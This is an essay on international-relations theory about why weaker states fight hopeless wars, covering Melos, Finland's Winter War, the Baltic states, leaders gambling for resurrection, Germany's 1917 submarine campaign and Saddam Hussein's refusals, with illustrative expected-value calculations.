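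The history blog post *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* on ACOUP observes that Thucydides's Greek readers knew Athens had gone on to lose the war, as the Melians had warned it might. The Spartans expelled the Athenian settlers in 405 BC and brought the surviving Melians home. But Athens's defeat strengthens the case for submission, because many of its subjects regained their independence during or after the war, and the Melians might have done so too if they had accepted the terms.

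Resistance was therefore a bad bet even given what the Melians knew in 416 BC, unless they put a very low value on life under Athens. Their belief that Sparta would rescue them was specific and not absurd, but the best available evidence was against it.

### After the hope has failed

Mistaken hope explains the Melians' refusal to surrender in the summer better than it explains the resistance that followed. Each month without a Spartan fleet should have lowered their estimate of their chances. Bosworth thinks they kept hoping until the Athenian reinforcements arrived, and their successful raids may have helped sustain that hope.

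But by then even a nearly hopeless defense could seem better than surrender, because the Melians' earlier refusal had made surrender much worse. In the summer they could have avoided war by becoming tribute-paying allies. Thucydides records no later offer of those terms, and the fate of Scione suggested that surrender after a long siege might mean death or slavery. If independence is worth 1, life as a tributary 0.5, and death or slavery 0, rejecting the summer terms was justified only with at least an even chance of success. One chance in a hundred is enough to justify fighting on if surrender also means death or slavery.

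A defender can also replace one hope with another, as Japan's leaders did in the summer of 1945 when they hoped Moscow would mediate. Private information is less likely to prolong a lopsided war, because the fighting soon shows which side was right about the odds. If a government fights on after that, with no prospect of rescue and tolerable terms still available, it must have a reason other than a mistake about its chances.

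## Fear that the first concession will not be the last: the Winter War

A weaker state that knows its chances are poor may still refuse terms because it expects the stronger state to take what it gives and then ask for more. In the simple ultimatum model, a state that hands over part of the disputed good is certain to keep the rest. Finland's government did not believe that concessions would guarantee this in the autumn of 1939, when the Soviet Union asked it for islands, a naval base and a strip of border land near Leningrad. Fearon names distrust of Stalin as one of the main reasons the Finns were so reluctant to agree. The Red Army invaded on November 30.

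### Two reasons to distrust a promise

A weaker state may not know what its enemy wants. A neighbor that asks for a naval base may want only the base, or it may want the whole country and plan to take the rest later. It would describe its aims the same way in either case. Even a ruler who sincerely wants only the base may later want more.

A commitment problem can arise without any such doubt. In Fearon's version, both sides fully understand each other's aims, and those aims never change, but one side is about to become stronger and will then be able to demand more and get it. Before 1914, for example, Austria-Hungary feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to head off an attack by promising restraint in the Balkans. But once Russia's army had grown, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have had good reason to adopt one whether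 or not it wanted to conquer Austria. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position mainly fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack.

Evidence such as a long record of keeping agreements can reduce doubt about an enemy's aims, but it does nothing to solve a commitment problem. Solving one requires a deal that leaves the balance of power unchanged, or an outsider strong enough to enforce the terms. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a coercer needs a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat, and that its power and its reputation for restraint determine whether the target believes the promise. Such a reputation mostly helps with doubts about aims. Great power tends to worsen the commitment problem, because nobody can punish a very strong state for breaking its word.

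### How likely betrayal has to be

Both kinds of distrust enter the weaker state's calculation as a probability, q, that the victor will break the deal. If it does, the weaker state loses the whole disputed good and suffers a further loss L, such as occupation or mass deportation. Losing a war may also bring a further loss, M, on top of the cost of the fighting. As before, p is the weaker state's chance of winning and c is what it loses by fighting. War is then worth

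p − c − (1 − p)M,

and conceding is worth

(1 − q)(1 − d) − qL.

Suppose a state faces a hopeless war, which it has a chance p = 0.02 of winning. It loses c = 0.1 by fighting and a further M = 0.5 if defeated, so war is worth 0.02 − 0.1 − 0.49 = −0.57. The stronger state demands d = 0.4 of the good. Conceding is worth 0.6 if the stronger state keeps its word, and −1 if it takes the rest and inflicts a further loss of L = 1, equal to the value of the whole good. If the chance of betrayal is q, conceding is worth 0.6 − 1.6q on average, and fighting is the better choice only if q is above about 0.73.

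The threshold depends heavily on how bad defeat is:

| Further loss from defeat (M) | Fighting pays if the chance of betrayal is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 88% |
| 1 | never |

In the last row, defeat is as bad as betrayal. War is then worth −1.06 to the state, less than the −1 it gets from conceding to an enemy that is certain to cheat. Knowing that the enemy will cheat is therefore not enough to justify a hopeless war. Betrayal must also be worse than defeat, or the stakes must be so large that even a 2 percent chance of victory matters.

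Very large stakes strengthen the case for fighting less than one might expect. If betrayal and defeat each mean a loss of 10 instead of 1, fighting is the better choice only if betrayal is about 99 percent certain. As the stakes grow further, the threshold falls toward 98 percent, which is 1 − p. A state that faces the same catastrophe whether it loses a war or concedes and is betrayed should fight only if it is more likely to win than its enemy is to keep its word.

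So the argument usually depends on betrayal being worse than defeat, which isn't always true. For Melos, defeat was as bad as any betrayal could have been. But a state that fights may exhaust the enemy or gain enough time for others to intervene, and the victor may then settle for less than total control. A state that has already let enemy troops into its harbors and forts can do none of this if the enemy turns on it.

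The inequality also leaves out the option of conceding now and fighting later if cheated. If the state's chances are no worse by then, it has lost nothing by waiting and might have avoided the war altogether. Fear of betrayal is therefore a reason to fight now only if conceding would make it harder to fight later.

### Land that decides the next war

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where the land each holds determines its chance of winning a future war. In each round, one state takes more land, and the other either accepts the loss or fights a war that permanently eliminates one of them.

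One might expect the victim to fight at once, since every slice makes it weaker. In fact it usually gives way. In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Let k be the cost of a war to the victim and δ the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. The largest slice it will give up without fighting is

k(1 − δ)².

If a war does the victim as much harm as losing all the land for one round (k = 1) and δ is 0.9, the slice is 0.01, or 1 percent of the land. Putting the war off for one round reduces its harm by a tenth, or 0.1. Losing 1 percent of the land forever means a loss of 0.01 a round, which also comes to 0.1 once later rounds are discounted. Because the gain from delay equals the loss of land, the victim lets the slice go. It faces the same choice next round, and it goes on losing 1 percent at a time until it has nothing left.

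If land had no effect on military power, the same aggressor could take 10 percent in the first round and would then stop. A victim that knows its concessions will weaken it therefore resists large demands harder, but it still loses everything in the end if the aggressor is patient. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", borrowing the phrase from Thomas Schelling. When small amounts of land matter less for military strength, the aggressor tends to stop at a rough balance.

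War breaks out if the aggressor cannot make each demand small enough to be worth conceding. A small piece of land, such as a river bank, a mountain pass or a belt of fortifications, may change the odds of winning the next war so sharply that giving it up is like giving up that war. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications, and Germany occupied Prague less than six months later. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same basic mechanism underlies all three commitment problems Fearon described in 1995. In each, a state that waits has to bargain later from a much weaker position.

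Suppose a state values everything in dispute at 1, has a 30 percent chance of winning it in a war, and would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.2 to it. Its enemy asks for a fortified ridge worth only 0.1. Without the ridge, the state's chance of winning would drop to 5 percent and war would be worth −0.05, so the enemy could then demand everything and get it. If that demand would come soon, the state does better to fight for the ridge.

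Now suppose the state had only a 5 percent chance of winning to begin with, and losing the ridge would reduce this to zero. Fighting now is worth −0.05, while handing over the ridge is worth at least 0, even if the state later has to surrender everything. The state should hand over the ridge, because its chance of victory is too small to be worth fighting a war to protect.

Fearon's general result is similar. With strategic land of this kind, moderate imbalances of power can cause war, while extreme imbalances should be peaceful. A very weak state in his model prefers to "go out of business" quietly. In a note, he therefore raises the question of why small states, such as Finland in 1939, sometimes fight great powers they can expect to lose to. He suggests reputation, hopes of foreign intervention, or leaders whose incentives differ from those of their citizens as possible explanations.

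This seems to conflict with his 1995 article, which uses the same Finnish war to illustrate the problem of strategic territory. The two can be reconciled if Finland's fortifications were useful even without giving it a chance of winning. A small army behind good defenses may be bound to lose and still inflict such heavy losses that the enemy settles for part of the country. In terms of the inequality, the fortifications keep M low. Giving them up barely changes p, which is already close to zero, but exposes the state to whatever the enemy wants to do next.

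### Fighting for a reputation

A concession can also invite further demands by revealing how much a state wants to avoid the harm of war. Giving up even a worthless island can reveal this to the enemy and to other states that are watching. Fearon suggests that the Finns, and later the Chechens, may have fought losing wars to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Fighting can prove determination because a state that was only pretending to be determined would not accept so much harm.

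*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this idea to explain why threats against much weaker states so often fail. If r is the harm that conceding does to a state's reputation, the state concedes only if 1 − d − r is at least p − c. A challenger that knows r can ask for less or offer something in return, and then even a target that cares a great deal about its reputation will accept. In the hopeless war above (p = 0.02, c = 0.1), a state whose r is 0.3 will give up at most 0.78. If the challenger thinks r is only 0.1, it will ask for 0.98, and the state will fight.

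Sechser argues that strong challengers are especially likely to underestimate how much a concession would damage the target's reputation, because military strength adds to their information problems. This differs from the argument that strong states gamble on larger demands. A powerful challenger could offer what it believes is a generous deal and still be refused.

Fighting a hopeless war for the sake of reputation makes sense only if the state expects to survive its defeat, since a reputation is useful only to a state that still exists. Treisman (2004) also argues in *Rational Appeasement* that fighting uses up the soldiers and money a state would need against the next challenger, so appeasing one enemy may leave it better able to deter the others. This applies most clearly to a state with several enemies. Finland was worried mainly about one, but an army worn out by fighting the Soviet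 Union that winter would be less prepared for a second Soviet attack.

### What Stalin asked for

Stalin's stated concern was Leningrad, which lay about twenty miles from the Finnish border. He feared that Germany would attack it through Finland, with or without Finnish consent. In October 1939 Soviet negotiators asked for a thirty-year lease on a naval base at Hanko, at the mouth of the Gulf of Finland, and for several islands in the gulf. They also wanted to move the border farther from Leningrad on the Karelian Isthmus, the neck of land between the gulf and Lake Ladoga, and to have both countries dismantle their border fortifications there. In exchange they offered a thinly populated part of Soviet Karelia about twice as large as the land they asked for.

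This kind of exchange looks like the side payment that Sechser recommends. It also resembles the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Fearon explains that this could prevent war because it restored the balance of power. The Soviet offer included a generous amount of land, but forest in Soviet Karelia did not restore the balance for Finland, whose best defensive position was on the isthmus.

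Finnish leaders disagreed about how much to give up. Juho Kusti Paasikivi, who led the delegation to Moscow, and Marshal Gustaf Mannerheim, who chaired the defense council, wanted to concede more than the cabinet did. Mannerheim thought the army was unready for war. The foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, believed Stalin was bluffing. The cabinet offered some islands and a smaller change to the border than Moscow demanded, but would not allow a Soviet base at Hanko.

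Stalin moderated his demands at several points. Sechser describes Soviet negotiators pointing at a map and repeatedly asking whether the Finns would give up one island or another. They were trying to find out how small a demand Finland would fight over, and the Finns saw this and refused to go along with it. Stalin could have accepted a Finnish counteroffer but was confident that Finland would not dare to fight. The talks broke down in November.

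Neither Erkko's belief that Stalin was bluffing nor distrust of Stalin would easily explain the refusal alone. Suppose the demand amounted to a tenth of what the Finns valued, and keep the other figures used above (p = 0.02, c = 0.1, M = 0.5, L = 1). If the Finns were sure Stalin would attack, they should have refused only if they thought the chance of later betrayal was above 77 percent. If they fully trusted him to stop at a tenth, they should have refused only if they thought the chance of an attack was below about 6 percent. Much milder doubts are enough when the two are combined. If the chance of an attack was 30 percent, refusing was better as long as the chance of betrayal was above about 20 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how a cabinet with moderate doubts about both the threat and the promise could reasonably have said no.

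### From the invasion to the peace

Within two days of the invasion, Moscow had recognized a government of Finnish Communists led by Otto Kuusinen, who had lived in exile in the Soviet Union since the Finnish civil war of 1918. The Soviets installed him in the border town of Terijoki and refused to deal with the government in Helsinki.

Batten School's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (2022) describes Stalin's aim in invading as capturing territory and replacing Finland's democracy with a puppet regime. That is probably right about the invasion, but it is weaker evidence of what he wanted in October, when he was still haggling over islands. Kuusinen's puppet government was ready almost as soon as the invasion began, so Soviet officials must have prepared it beforehand, but they may have done so only after the talks had failed.

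After Kuusinen's appearance, defeat seemed likely to the Finns to mean Communist rule, which was about the worst they had feared from conceding. In the inequality, this raises M to the level of L, which by itself should make giving in more attractive. But there were no longer any limited terms to accept. Surrender meant handing the country to Kuusinen, so even a small chance of holding out was worth a great deal.

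The Finnish army held the isthmus through December and January and destroyed large Soviet columns in the forests farther north. At the end of January Moscow signaled that it would negotiate with Helsinki after all, and dropped Kuusinen. Sechser notes that Stalin had worried from the start that a war might bring in Britain, France or the United States, and by then Britain and France were planning to send troops. In February the Red Army broke through the Finnish defenses on the isthmus. Finland signed a peace treaty in Moscow on March 12.

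Finland gave up the whole isthmus, including the city of Viipuri, and land farther north, and it leased Hanko to the Soviet Union. The losses came to about a tenth of its territory, and it received no land in exchange. More than 400,000 people, about one Finn in nine, left their homes in the ceded areas. About 25,000 Finns had died. The Soviet dead numbered perhaps 127,000, by the estimate Sechser uses.

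Finland lost more in the war than Stalin had first demanded, but it kept its government and its army. If the Finns had known in October that defeat would still leave them with four-fifths of what they valued, war would have been worth about 0.70 to them (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.8 − 0.1). A safe concession of one-tenth was worth 0.90, so a 10 percent chance of betrayal would have been enough to justify fighting. They did not know this. The outcome depended on Stalin's fear of the western powers and on how badly his army performed, and according to the Batten School article, the strength of the resistance surprised even the Finns.

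### Three neighbors that conceded

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania faced similar demands a few weeks earlier. Between September 28 and October 10, 1939, each signed a pact that allowed Soviet troops at bases on its territory. The Soviet Union promised to respect the three states' sovereignty. Lithuania also received the city and region of Vilnius in return, which the Soviet Union had just taken from Poland.

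The promise lasted less than nine months. In June 1940 Moscow accused all three governments of breaking the pacts and demanded that they resign and admit more troops. With Soviet garrisons already inside their borders, none of them fought. The Soviet Union staged elections in July and annexed all three countries in August. In June 1941 it deported tens of thousands of their people to Siberia and elsewhere. The three states did not regain independence until 1991.

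The Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states after they gave in to its demands, but Finland fought and stayed independent. Some of the evidence suggests that Stalin had the same plan for all four countries, and that the war saved Finland. The secret protocol to the Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939 put Finland in the Soviet sphere along with Estonia and Latvia. In November 1940 Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Hitler that he wanted to settle the Finnish question on the same scale as Bessarabia, a Romanian province that the Soviet Union had annexed that summer.

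But we cannot infer from the annexations what Stalin intended in October 1939. Germany defeated France in June 1940, the month of the Soviet ultimatums, and Stalin may have decided only then that bases were not enough. If so, the annexations resulted from a change of plan or a commitment problem rather than a plan he had hidden from the start. The Finns also could not have considered the annexations when they made their decision. In October they knew only that their neighbors had let in Soviet troops. The fate of Czechoslovakia was better evidence, though it was Hitler who had broken his word there.

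Stalin's demands also differed. He wanted large garrisons in the Baltic states, and the one in Estonia outnumbered the country's peacetime army. From Finland he wanted one base and a border farther from Leningrad. Finland was larger and harder to invade, and was not on the main route between Germany and Moscow. Stalin might have left it alone after a deal in 1939, or he might have used Hanko and the isthmus to take the rest in 1940. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to promise restraint "may have led or contributed to" the war.

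It is also uncertain whether the war saved Finland. Molotov made his request to Hitler eight months after the peace, so the Soviet leaders still wanted the country, and Hitler refused because he wanted Finland's nickel and timber and no new war in the Baltic. The case that fighting earned Finland a lasting reputation rests more on what happened after 1944, when Stalin still did not occupy the country even though it had lost a second war against the Soviet Union. History Today's *‘How Finland Survived Stalin’ by Kimmo Rentola review* reports Rentola's argument that good Soviet-Finnish relations after the Second World War owed a great deal to how well the Finns had fought, which seems to have given Stalin a lasting admiration for them as soldiers. By then the Finns had made that impression in two wars, not in the Winter War alone.

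Fighting did not always save a country, either. Poland resisted Germany in September 1939, and within five weeks Germany and the Soviet Union had divided it between them.

The comparison does show that conceding the bases did not keep the Baltic states safe, and that a Soviet guarantee of sovereignty offered little protection by the summer of 1940. Finnish distrust was therefore reasonable. Whether it justified a war depends on the odds and on how bad defeat would have been, neither of which can be determined from the Baltic states' experience.

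### Is the present demand enough?

Haun rejects the commitment problem as the main reason weak states resist. He argues that they care less about future crises than about surviving the present one. A powerful state that chooses to coerce instead of invading has to demand a lot to make coercion worthwhile, and its demands, such as part of the homeland or a change of regime, often directly threaten the target's survival. No threat will persuade a state to agree to its own destruction while it can still resist. The Bosnian Serbs, for example, refused every peace plan from 1992 to 1995 that required them to give up territory, and accepted the loss of their western lands only after an enemy offensive had taken them. Syria withdrew its forces from Jordan under pressure in 1970 because doing so did not endanger Syria itself.

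Haun's argument is strong when the coercing state demands everything. In March 2003, the United States demanded that Saddam Hussein leave Iraq, so he did not need to speculate about later demands.

The argument is weaker for partial demands. Finland could have gone on governing itself without a few islands and a strip of the isthmus. Losing them threatened its survival because of what the Soviet Union might do once it had them. Haun counts any demand for homeland territory as a threat to a state's sovereignty, but he admits in a note that Czechoslovakia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all gave in to such demands. He calls these cases rare, but all four occurred within less than two years, in the same part of Europe as Finland. If the loss of homeland were enough to make a state fight, all four should have fought.

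The peace of March 1940 is harder to explain by the commitment problem. Finland gave up far more strategic land than Stalin had wanted in October 1939, including the whole isthmus, and his promises were no easier to enforce. If only fear of the next demand had kept the Finns from a deal, they should have been even less willing to accept this one.

Part of the answer is that fighting on had become less useful. The defenses that made the isthmus valuable were already broken, so ceding it no longer meant giving up much protection. The war may also have lowered the Finns' estimate of q, because Stalin had abandoned the puppet government he had set up to rule them and now knew roughly how hard it would be to try again.

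## Leaders who lose by settling: gambling and personal survival

Risto Ryti, Finland's prime minister, signed the peace of March 1940, which ceded about a tenth of the country, and he became president nine months later. Few leaders who lose a war can count on staying in power. A leader who would lose his office, and perhaps his freedom or his life, by accepting terms may prefer to fight on at odds that hardly anyone else in the country would choose.

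Political scientists say a leader is gambling for resurrection when settling would finish him, so he keeps fighting for a small chance of an outcome that saves him. Unlike an optimist, which the rulers of Melos seem to have been, he may know exactly how small the chance is. Better information would change an optimist's mind but not his. Not every leader who fears removal gambles. A dictator who thinks defeat would bring on a coup has good reason to make peace early, and he gambles only if peace would bring him down too.

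### How the gamble works

Suppose a war is going badly. On a scale from 0 (total defeat) to 100 (total victory), the best settlement available is worth 40 to the country. The leader keeps office only if the war ends at 50 or better. Fighting on has a 10 percent chance of ending at 60 and a 90 percent chance of ending at 0.

For the country, fighting on is worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 0 = 6, far less than the 40 it would get by settling. But a leader who cares only about staying in office will fight, because settling would end his career and fighting gives him a one in ten chance of keeping it. The country is then 34 points worse off on average. A slightly better offer wouldn't change his decision, because even an offer of 49 would remove him from office.

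Now suppose that he can have a safe retirement if he settles, and that it is worth a fifth as much to him as office. Settling is then worth 0.2 to him and fighting 0.1, so he settles. This works only if he forfeits the retirement by fighting. If he could retire just as safely after a total defeat, fighting on would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and he would gamble after all. More generally, let p be the chance that fighting saves him, r the value to him of life after a settlement, and b the value of life after a defeat. He settles if

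r > p + (1 − p)b.

If a leader would be as well off after defeat as after settling (r = b), he never settles unless he likes retirement at least as much as office. So a pleasant retirement will persuade a leader who prefers office to settle only if defeat would leave him personally worse off.

The example also assumes an extremely selfish leader. If he cares about his country at all, the 34 points it loses on average count against the gamble. He should take it only if he values his office at least 3.4 times as much as the difference between total victory and total defeat for his country. A politician facing an ordinary retirement probably doesn't value office that much, but a ruler who expects to be shot if he loses it might.

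### Why the public punishes failure

A public may throw out a leader who accepted 40 even when the alternative was worth only 6. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the public) depends on another (the agent, here the head of government) who knows more. Citizens know much less than their leader about a foreign conflict, so they cannot tell whether a war was a sensible idea when it began. They keep or remove him based on how it turned out.

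An example with invented numbers shows why the public might want to remove leaders who fail. A leader can start a promising war with an 80 percent chance of success or a reckless one with a 20 percent chance. Starting either war brings him glory worth 0.3 times as much as his office. If the public never removes anyone, he will start either war. If it removes leaders who fail, each war's value to him falls by his chance of losing office. The reckless war is then worth 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and the promising one 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so he starts only the promising one.

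The rule is crude, though, because one promising war in five fails anyway, and the public then removes a leader who made the right decision. Downs and Rocke say this hurts both, since the public may lose a good leader. The rule also gives a leader whose promising war has gone wrong a reason to keep fighting, because stopping counts as failure. The public can't solve this by forgiving leaders who settle, because a reckless leader could then start a war, enjoy the glory and settle as soon as things went badly.

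In this account, leaders prolong hopeless wars because the public is poorly informed. A well-informed public would end the war and would not need to judge its leader by the result.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, argue that leaders may gamble on war even when no one has private information. In their model, a leader stays in power if at least half of the selectorate, the people with a say in whether he stays, supports him. Each member is more likely to support him if the war turns out better. The members would be better off if they could make a believable promise to keep a leader who was in a bad position from the start. But they would have no reason to keep him after a bad result, so he wouldn't believe the promise.

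If s is the probability that any one member supports the leader, and the selectorate has n members, Goemans and Fey put his chance of staying in office at roughly

Φ[√n(s − ½)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Let s equal the share of the disputed goods that his country ends up with, and let n be 200. A leader who obtains 40 percent of the goods has an 8 percent chance of staying in office, and one who obtains 60 percent has a 92 percent chance. Almost all of the change happens in between.

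A leader heading for 40 percent should therefore welcome a coin flip between 20 and 60. His country still gets 40 on average, but his own chance of survival rises from 8 to about 46 percent. A leader heading for 60 should refuse a flip between 40 and 80, which would cut his chance from 92 to 54 percent. Fearon thought that few leaders like risk, but on this account they don't have to, because even a cautious leader becomes reckless when he is losing. He can make a war riskier by stripping troops from one part of the front to attack at another, or by trying a new weapon.

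### What the enemy will pay

The stronger side could in principle buy the gambler off. Whether it will depends on what its own leader needs.

Suppose the stronger side's leader expects to get 80 percent of the goods and needs half to stay in office, while the weaker side's leader expects 20 percent and needs two-thirds. The weaker side's leader does best with a gamble that has a 30 percent chance of bringing him exactly two-thirds and a 70 percent chance of bringing him nothing. To prevent it, the stronger side's leader would have to hand over about two-thirds of the goods and lose his own office. He prefers to let the gamble go ahead, since 70 percent of the time he gets everything and stays in power.

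If the weaker side's leader needs only 40 percent, his opponent can give him that, keep 60 and stay in office, and the war ends. When the stronger side makes the offer and the selectorates are large, Goemans and Fey's main theorem reduces to the rule that the leaders settle if the shares they need add up to less than the whole, and otherwise fight.

Their model leaves out the costs of war, but the gambler strictly prefers his gamble, so he would still take it if war had some costs. A more serious limitation is that only one side can make offers. If that is the losing side, its leader gambles even when some division of the goods would have kept both leaders in office. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold under more realistic bargaining, but they do not prove it.

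### Which leaders gamble

Fearon's puzzle starts from the fact that war leaves both states worse off than a deal would. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, examined how conflict and other factors affect how long leaders stay in office. They found that war does not necessarily shorten leaders' tenure, and that how much it harms or helps them depends heavily on their country's political institutions.

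*Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) looks at those institutions in more detail, distinguishing democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. *War and Punishment* (Goemans 2000) describes mixed regimes as having several competing groups and shutting much of the population out of power. A leader who loses a war may stay in power, lose power, or lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death. Only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to suffer this last outcome whether their defeat is moderate or severe. Accepting a moderate defeat therefore doesn't protect them, which gives them a strong reason to hold out for something better. According to Goemans, wars in which a mixed regime is losing last longer than others and kill more soldiers on both sides.

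The earlier inequality shows how this works. Let office be worth 1, a safe retirement 0.2 and punishment 0, and let fighting on offer a 10 percent chance of saving the leader's position:

| What happens to the leader | Settling | Fighting on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power if he settles, punishment after a disaster | 1 | 0.10 | Settle |
| Safe retirement if he settles, punishment after a disaster | 0.2 | 0.10 | Settle |
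| Safe retirement either way | 0.2 | 0.28 | Fight on |
| Punishment either way | 0 | 0.10 | Fight on |

A dictator who can keep power by stopping in time is in the top row, and the leader of a mixed regime is in the bottom row. Democratic leaders are harder to place. Goemans expects democracies to withdraw quickly from a war they are not winning, to appease the public. But a president who will lose the next election whatever he does, and will live comfortably afterward, is in the third row and should gamble, much like the leader in Downs and Rocke's model. He settles only if he would mind a disaster more than a moderate defeat, perhaps because of the disgrace or the harm to the country. With these numbers, life after a disaster has to be worth less than about 0.11 to him, roughly half as much as an ordinary retirement.

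Croco (2015) argues in *Peace at What Price?* that sorting leaders by regime type misses the differences between individuals. She calls leaders culpable if the public can credibly link them to the decision to enter the war, and compares them with leaders who had no part in it. In her statistical analysis, culpable leaders were significantly more likely to face punishment at home if they failed to win. This would help explain why some leaders stay in a war they are unlikely to win, while others give in when they could still fight. It also suggests that a country may make peace more easily after changing its leader, though a culpable leader has little reason to step aside.

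The fates of leaders who settled probably understate the danger of settling. Leaders who expected to hang if they made peace would have avoided making it, so those who did settle were disproportionately the ones with less to fear.

### Germany's submarine gamble

Goemans and Fey test their model on Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. Germany was not a small state facing an ultimatum, but its leaders had concluded by November 1914 that they could not beat the alliance against them if it held together. By the end of 1916, General Erich Ludendorff, one of the two men running the army, thought defeat was inevitable if the war went on.

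They also believed that a mediocre peace would ruin them. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in parliament before the war, and the landowners, industrialists and officers who dominated the government were unwilling to share power with them. They therefore had to reward the working class with the profits of victory instead of political reform. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned of an "insufficient peace" in which the people would get nothing for their sacrifices but higher taxes, and many predicted that it would bring down the monarchy. The government planned to settle Germans on annexed land in Poland and on the Baltic coast, and to make the enemy pay for the war.

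British leaders could settle for less and stay in power. They too worried about a rising working class, but they were willing to appease it with political concessions. One British lord compared Parliament to a traveler in a sledge who throws venison to the wolves behind him, in small pieces to make it last. In 1918 Parliament more than doubled the electorate.

On December 18, 1916, President Woodrow Wilson asked both sides for their peace terms. The new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, replied the next day that he wanted "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". The main guarantee was the destruction of Prussian militarism, which would also have destroyed the political power of the men who had to accept the terms. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse and might escalate instead. On December 28, the cabinet heard that Germany would probably begin an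 unrestricted submarine campaign from March.

The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted such a campaign. He called it an all-or-nothing bet with Germany's existence as a great power at stake, because it would probably bring the United States into the war. The army's leaders also expected this. The day before the decision, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg summed up a meeting with Ludendorff and the navy's chief of staff with the words "We count upon war with America". When Bethmann asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong, the navy asked where he thought it would be without the submarines, since exhaustion would force it to beg for peace by autumn. Foreign Secretary Arthur Zimmermann said he would be the first to reject the idea if anyone could show him another way to a reasonable peace.

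The Kaiser approved the campaign on January 9. The United States declared war in April.

Goemans and Fey also argue against two of the usual explanations. The first is that Germany was trying to show its resolve. The British would have learned little from a third campaign, because Germany had already begun such campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times under pressure from neutral states. The second is that Germany's leaders wanted better terms because they did not trust their enemies to keep a bargain. If so, they should have asked for land that would help in the next war. Instead they were willing, against the army's wishes, to restore Belgium on certain conditions to get back their colonies, which would have been of little use in a European war but might have enriched German workers.

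The evidence that the rulers wanted a profitable peace in order to stay in power is strong, but it is less clear that their gamble was a bad one for Germany. Some of them were optimistic, since the navy had promised to weaken Britain enough to force it to negotiate before the Americans could arrive in strength. And if Germany was going to lose completely anyway, a desperate bet might have made sense for the whole country. The argument that the gamble was bad for Germany depends on whether there was a peace that most Germans could have lived with but their rulers could not. Lloyd George's terms may have been such a peace. Germans would have lost land and money through restitution and reparations, but most of them had no privileges to lose.

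The war ended with the revolution Germany's rulers had feared. The Kaiser fled to the Netherlands in November 1918 and lived there until his death in 1941, because the Dutch refused to hand him over. If he had been sure of such a comfortable exile after total defeat, he would have had even less reason to settle earlier.

### When giving in is the danger

The arguments so far depend on how the war ends, but a leader may also be in danger because he gives in, even if the terms are mild. In *On Death Ground*, Haun (2010) expects resistance when a demand threatens the survival of the state, its regime or its leader. Agreeing to a demand that leaves the state intact could still make the regime look weak to people plotting a revolt, or loosen the leader's hold on his own regime.

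A leader in this position has reason to fight even if he is certain to lose. He might, for example, have a 30 percent chance of staying in power if he gives in at once, but a 60 percent chance if he gives in after a short, unsuccessful fight. Haun describes leaders who resist at first and provoke a limited American attack to show their resolve to the people who might remove them, after which they can back down. This strategy is rational only if the attack stays limited, so it explains enduring a bombing campaign better than it explains fighting to the finish.

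Haun tested his theory against the commitment problem using 116 crises between great powers and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003. He concludes that great powers have mostly overcome the commitment problem, for example by forming coalitions, bringing in other great powers as third parties, or exchanging concessions step by step. He points out that weak states gave in to coercion in just over half of these crises, although the great powers' promises were always hard to enforce. This shows that distrust alone doesn't always prevent a deal, but it doesn't show what prevented one in the other crises, where the promises may have been less believable.

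The theory is also too easy to fit to a refusal after the fact, because almost any concession embarrasses somebody in power and the threat to survival can be found at any of three levels. A fair test needs a leader who faced several demands, some more dangerous to him than others, as Saddam Hussein did.

### Saddam Hussein's refusals

In January 1991 Saddam let the deadline for leaving Kuwait pass. He may have feared that he would lose power if he withdrew, since he had publicly annexed Kuwait and would have had to explain giving it up, but the White House expected him to survive if he complied. He also still had hopes for the war. He fired missiles at Israel to draw it into the conflict and sent troops into Saudi Arabia to provoke an early ground battle, but Israel stayed out and the coalition went on bombing.

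By late February Saddam's hopes had faded, and he was ready to leave within the twenty-one days of the Soviet plan, but not within Bush's forty-eight hours. He would have lost Kuwait either way, but meeting Bush's deadline would have meant leaving his heavy weapons behind, which would have exposed his southern border and encouraged his enemies at home. This supports Haun, because Saddam's answer changed when the danger to his regime changed, even though the territory at stake was the same. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Soviet plan would also have suspended the sanctions on Iraq.

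Shia and Kurdish Iraqis did rebel after the war, which Haun takes as a sign that Saddam's fears were justified. But they rebelled after the coalition had routed his army, not after a retreat. Their revolt shows that he was vulnerable once he looked weak, but not that giving in would have made him look weaker than losing did. He crushed the rebels and ruled for another twelve years, partly because Bush stopped the ground war once Kuwait was free.

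In the crisis of 2002–03, Saddam agreed to comply with a UN resolution on his weapons, which by Haun's account deprived President George W. Bush of the excuse for war he wanted. Saddam then refused Bush's demand in March 2003 that he leave Iraq. The theory predicts both responses, because only the second demand would have removed him from power.

The simpler reading of the second refusal is that Iraq's president was protecting himself, though Haun presents it as a state protecting its independence. Iraq could have survived losing him, and Iraqis might well have preferred that to an invasion, but they had no say.

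### Offers of exile

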